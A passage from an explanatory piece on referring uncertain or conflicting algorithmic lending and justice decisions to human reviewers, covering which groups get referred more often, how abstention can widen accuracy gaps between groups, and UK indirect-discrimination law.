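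The lender can reduce this risk by setting a deadline and deciding in advance what happens if no officer has decided the case by then. Approving the loan at the deadline would make the lender bear the consequences of delay and give it a reason to employ enough officers. It would also mean lending to some people who default, and a lender with a long queue could end up applying the most-favourable rule by accident. Letting the ensemble decide at the deadline would avoid these automatic approvals, but the applicant would get the same decision as without a referral, only later.

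### Which groups face more referrals

Models often conflict more for some groups than for others. In the data on violent rearrest that Marx and colleagues studied, a court that referred every conflict would have referred African-American defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Ganesh and colleagues found that in a dataset of face photographs, low self-consistency was twice as common among Asian people as in any other racial group. Models disagreed about whether a comment was toxic for about 68% of online comments that mentioned Muslims. In the face data, adjusting thresholds for fairness made predictions less consistent for every group, so a lender that makes this adjustment may have to refer more people.

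Abstention can also leave a group worse off among the cases the system still decides. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstaining on uncertain cases usually improves average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. An organisation that checked only the average would miss the wider gap. Abstention could still work well with models that were equally accurate for each group beforehand.

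More referrals aren't necessarily a disadvantage for a group, because they may lead to more careful decisions, but they help only if the people who receive the cases judge them fairly. The field studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. Workers who screened reports of child abuse and neglect reduced the gap between Black and white children in the rate of further investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges departed from a recommended bail decision more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

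Sargeant and colleagues argue that referring one group more often to slower, less consistent human review could be unlawful indirect discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. The referral rule doesn't mention race or sex, but it can still put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If it does, the lender would have to show that referral was a proportionate way of reducing errors, and that a less discriminatory method, such as recalibrating the model or showing the score with a warning, wouldn't work.

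The analysis covers systems that refer people to a human when a single model's score is uncertain, but the reasoning applies equally when models conflict. The argument is stronger for lending, where most applicants get a quick automated answer, than for sentencing, where everyone is entitled to expect a human decision. In either case, the organisation should compare how often it refers people in each group, how long they wait, and how many eventually get the favourable decision.
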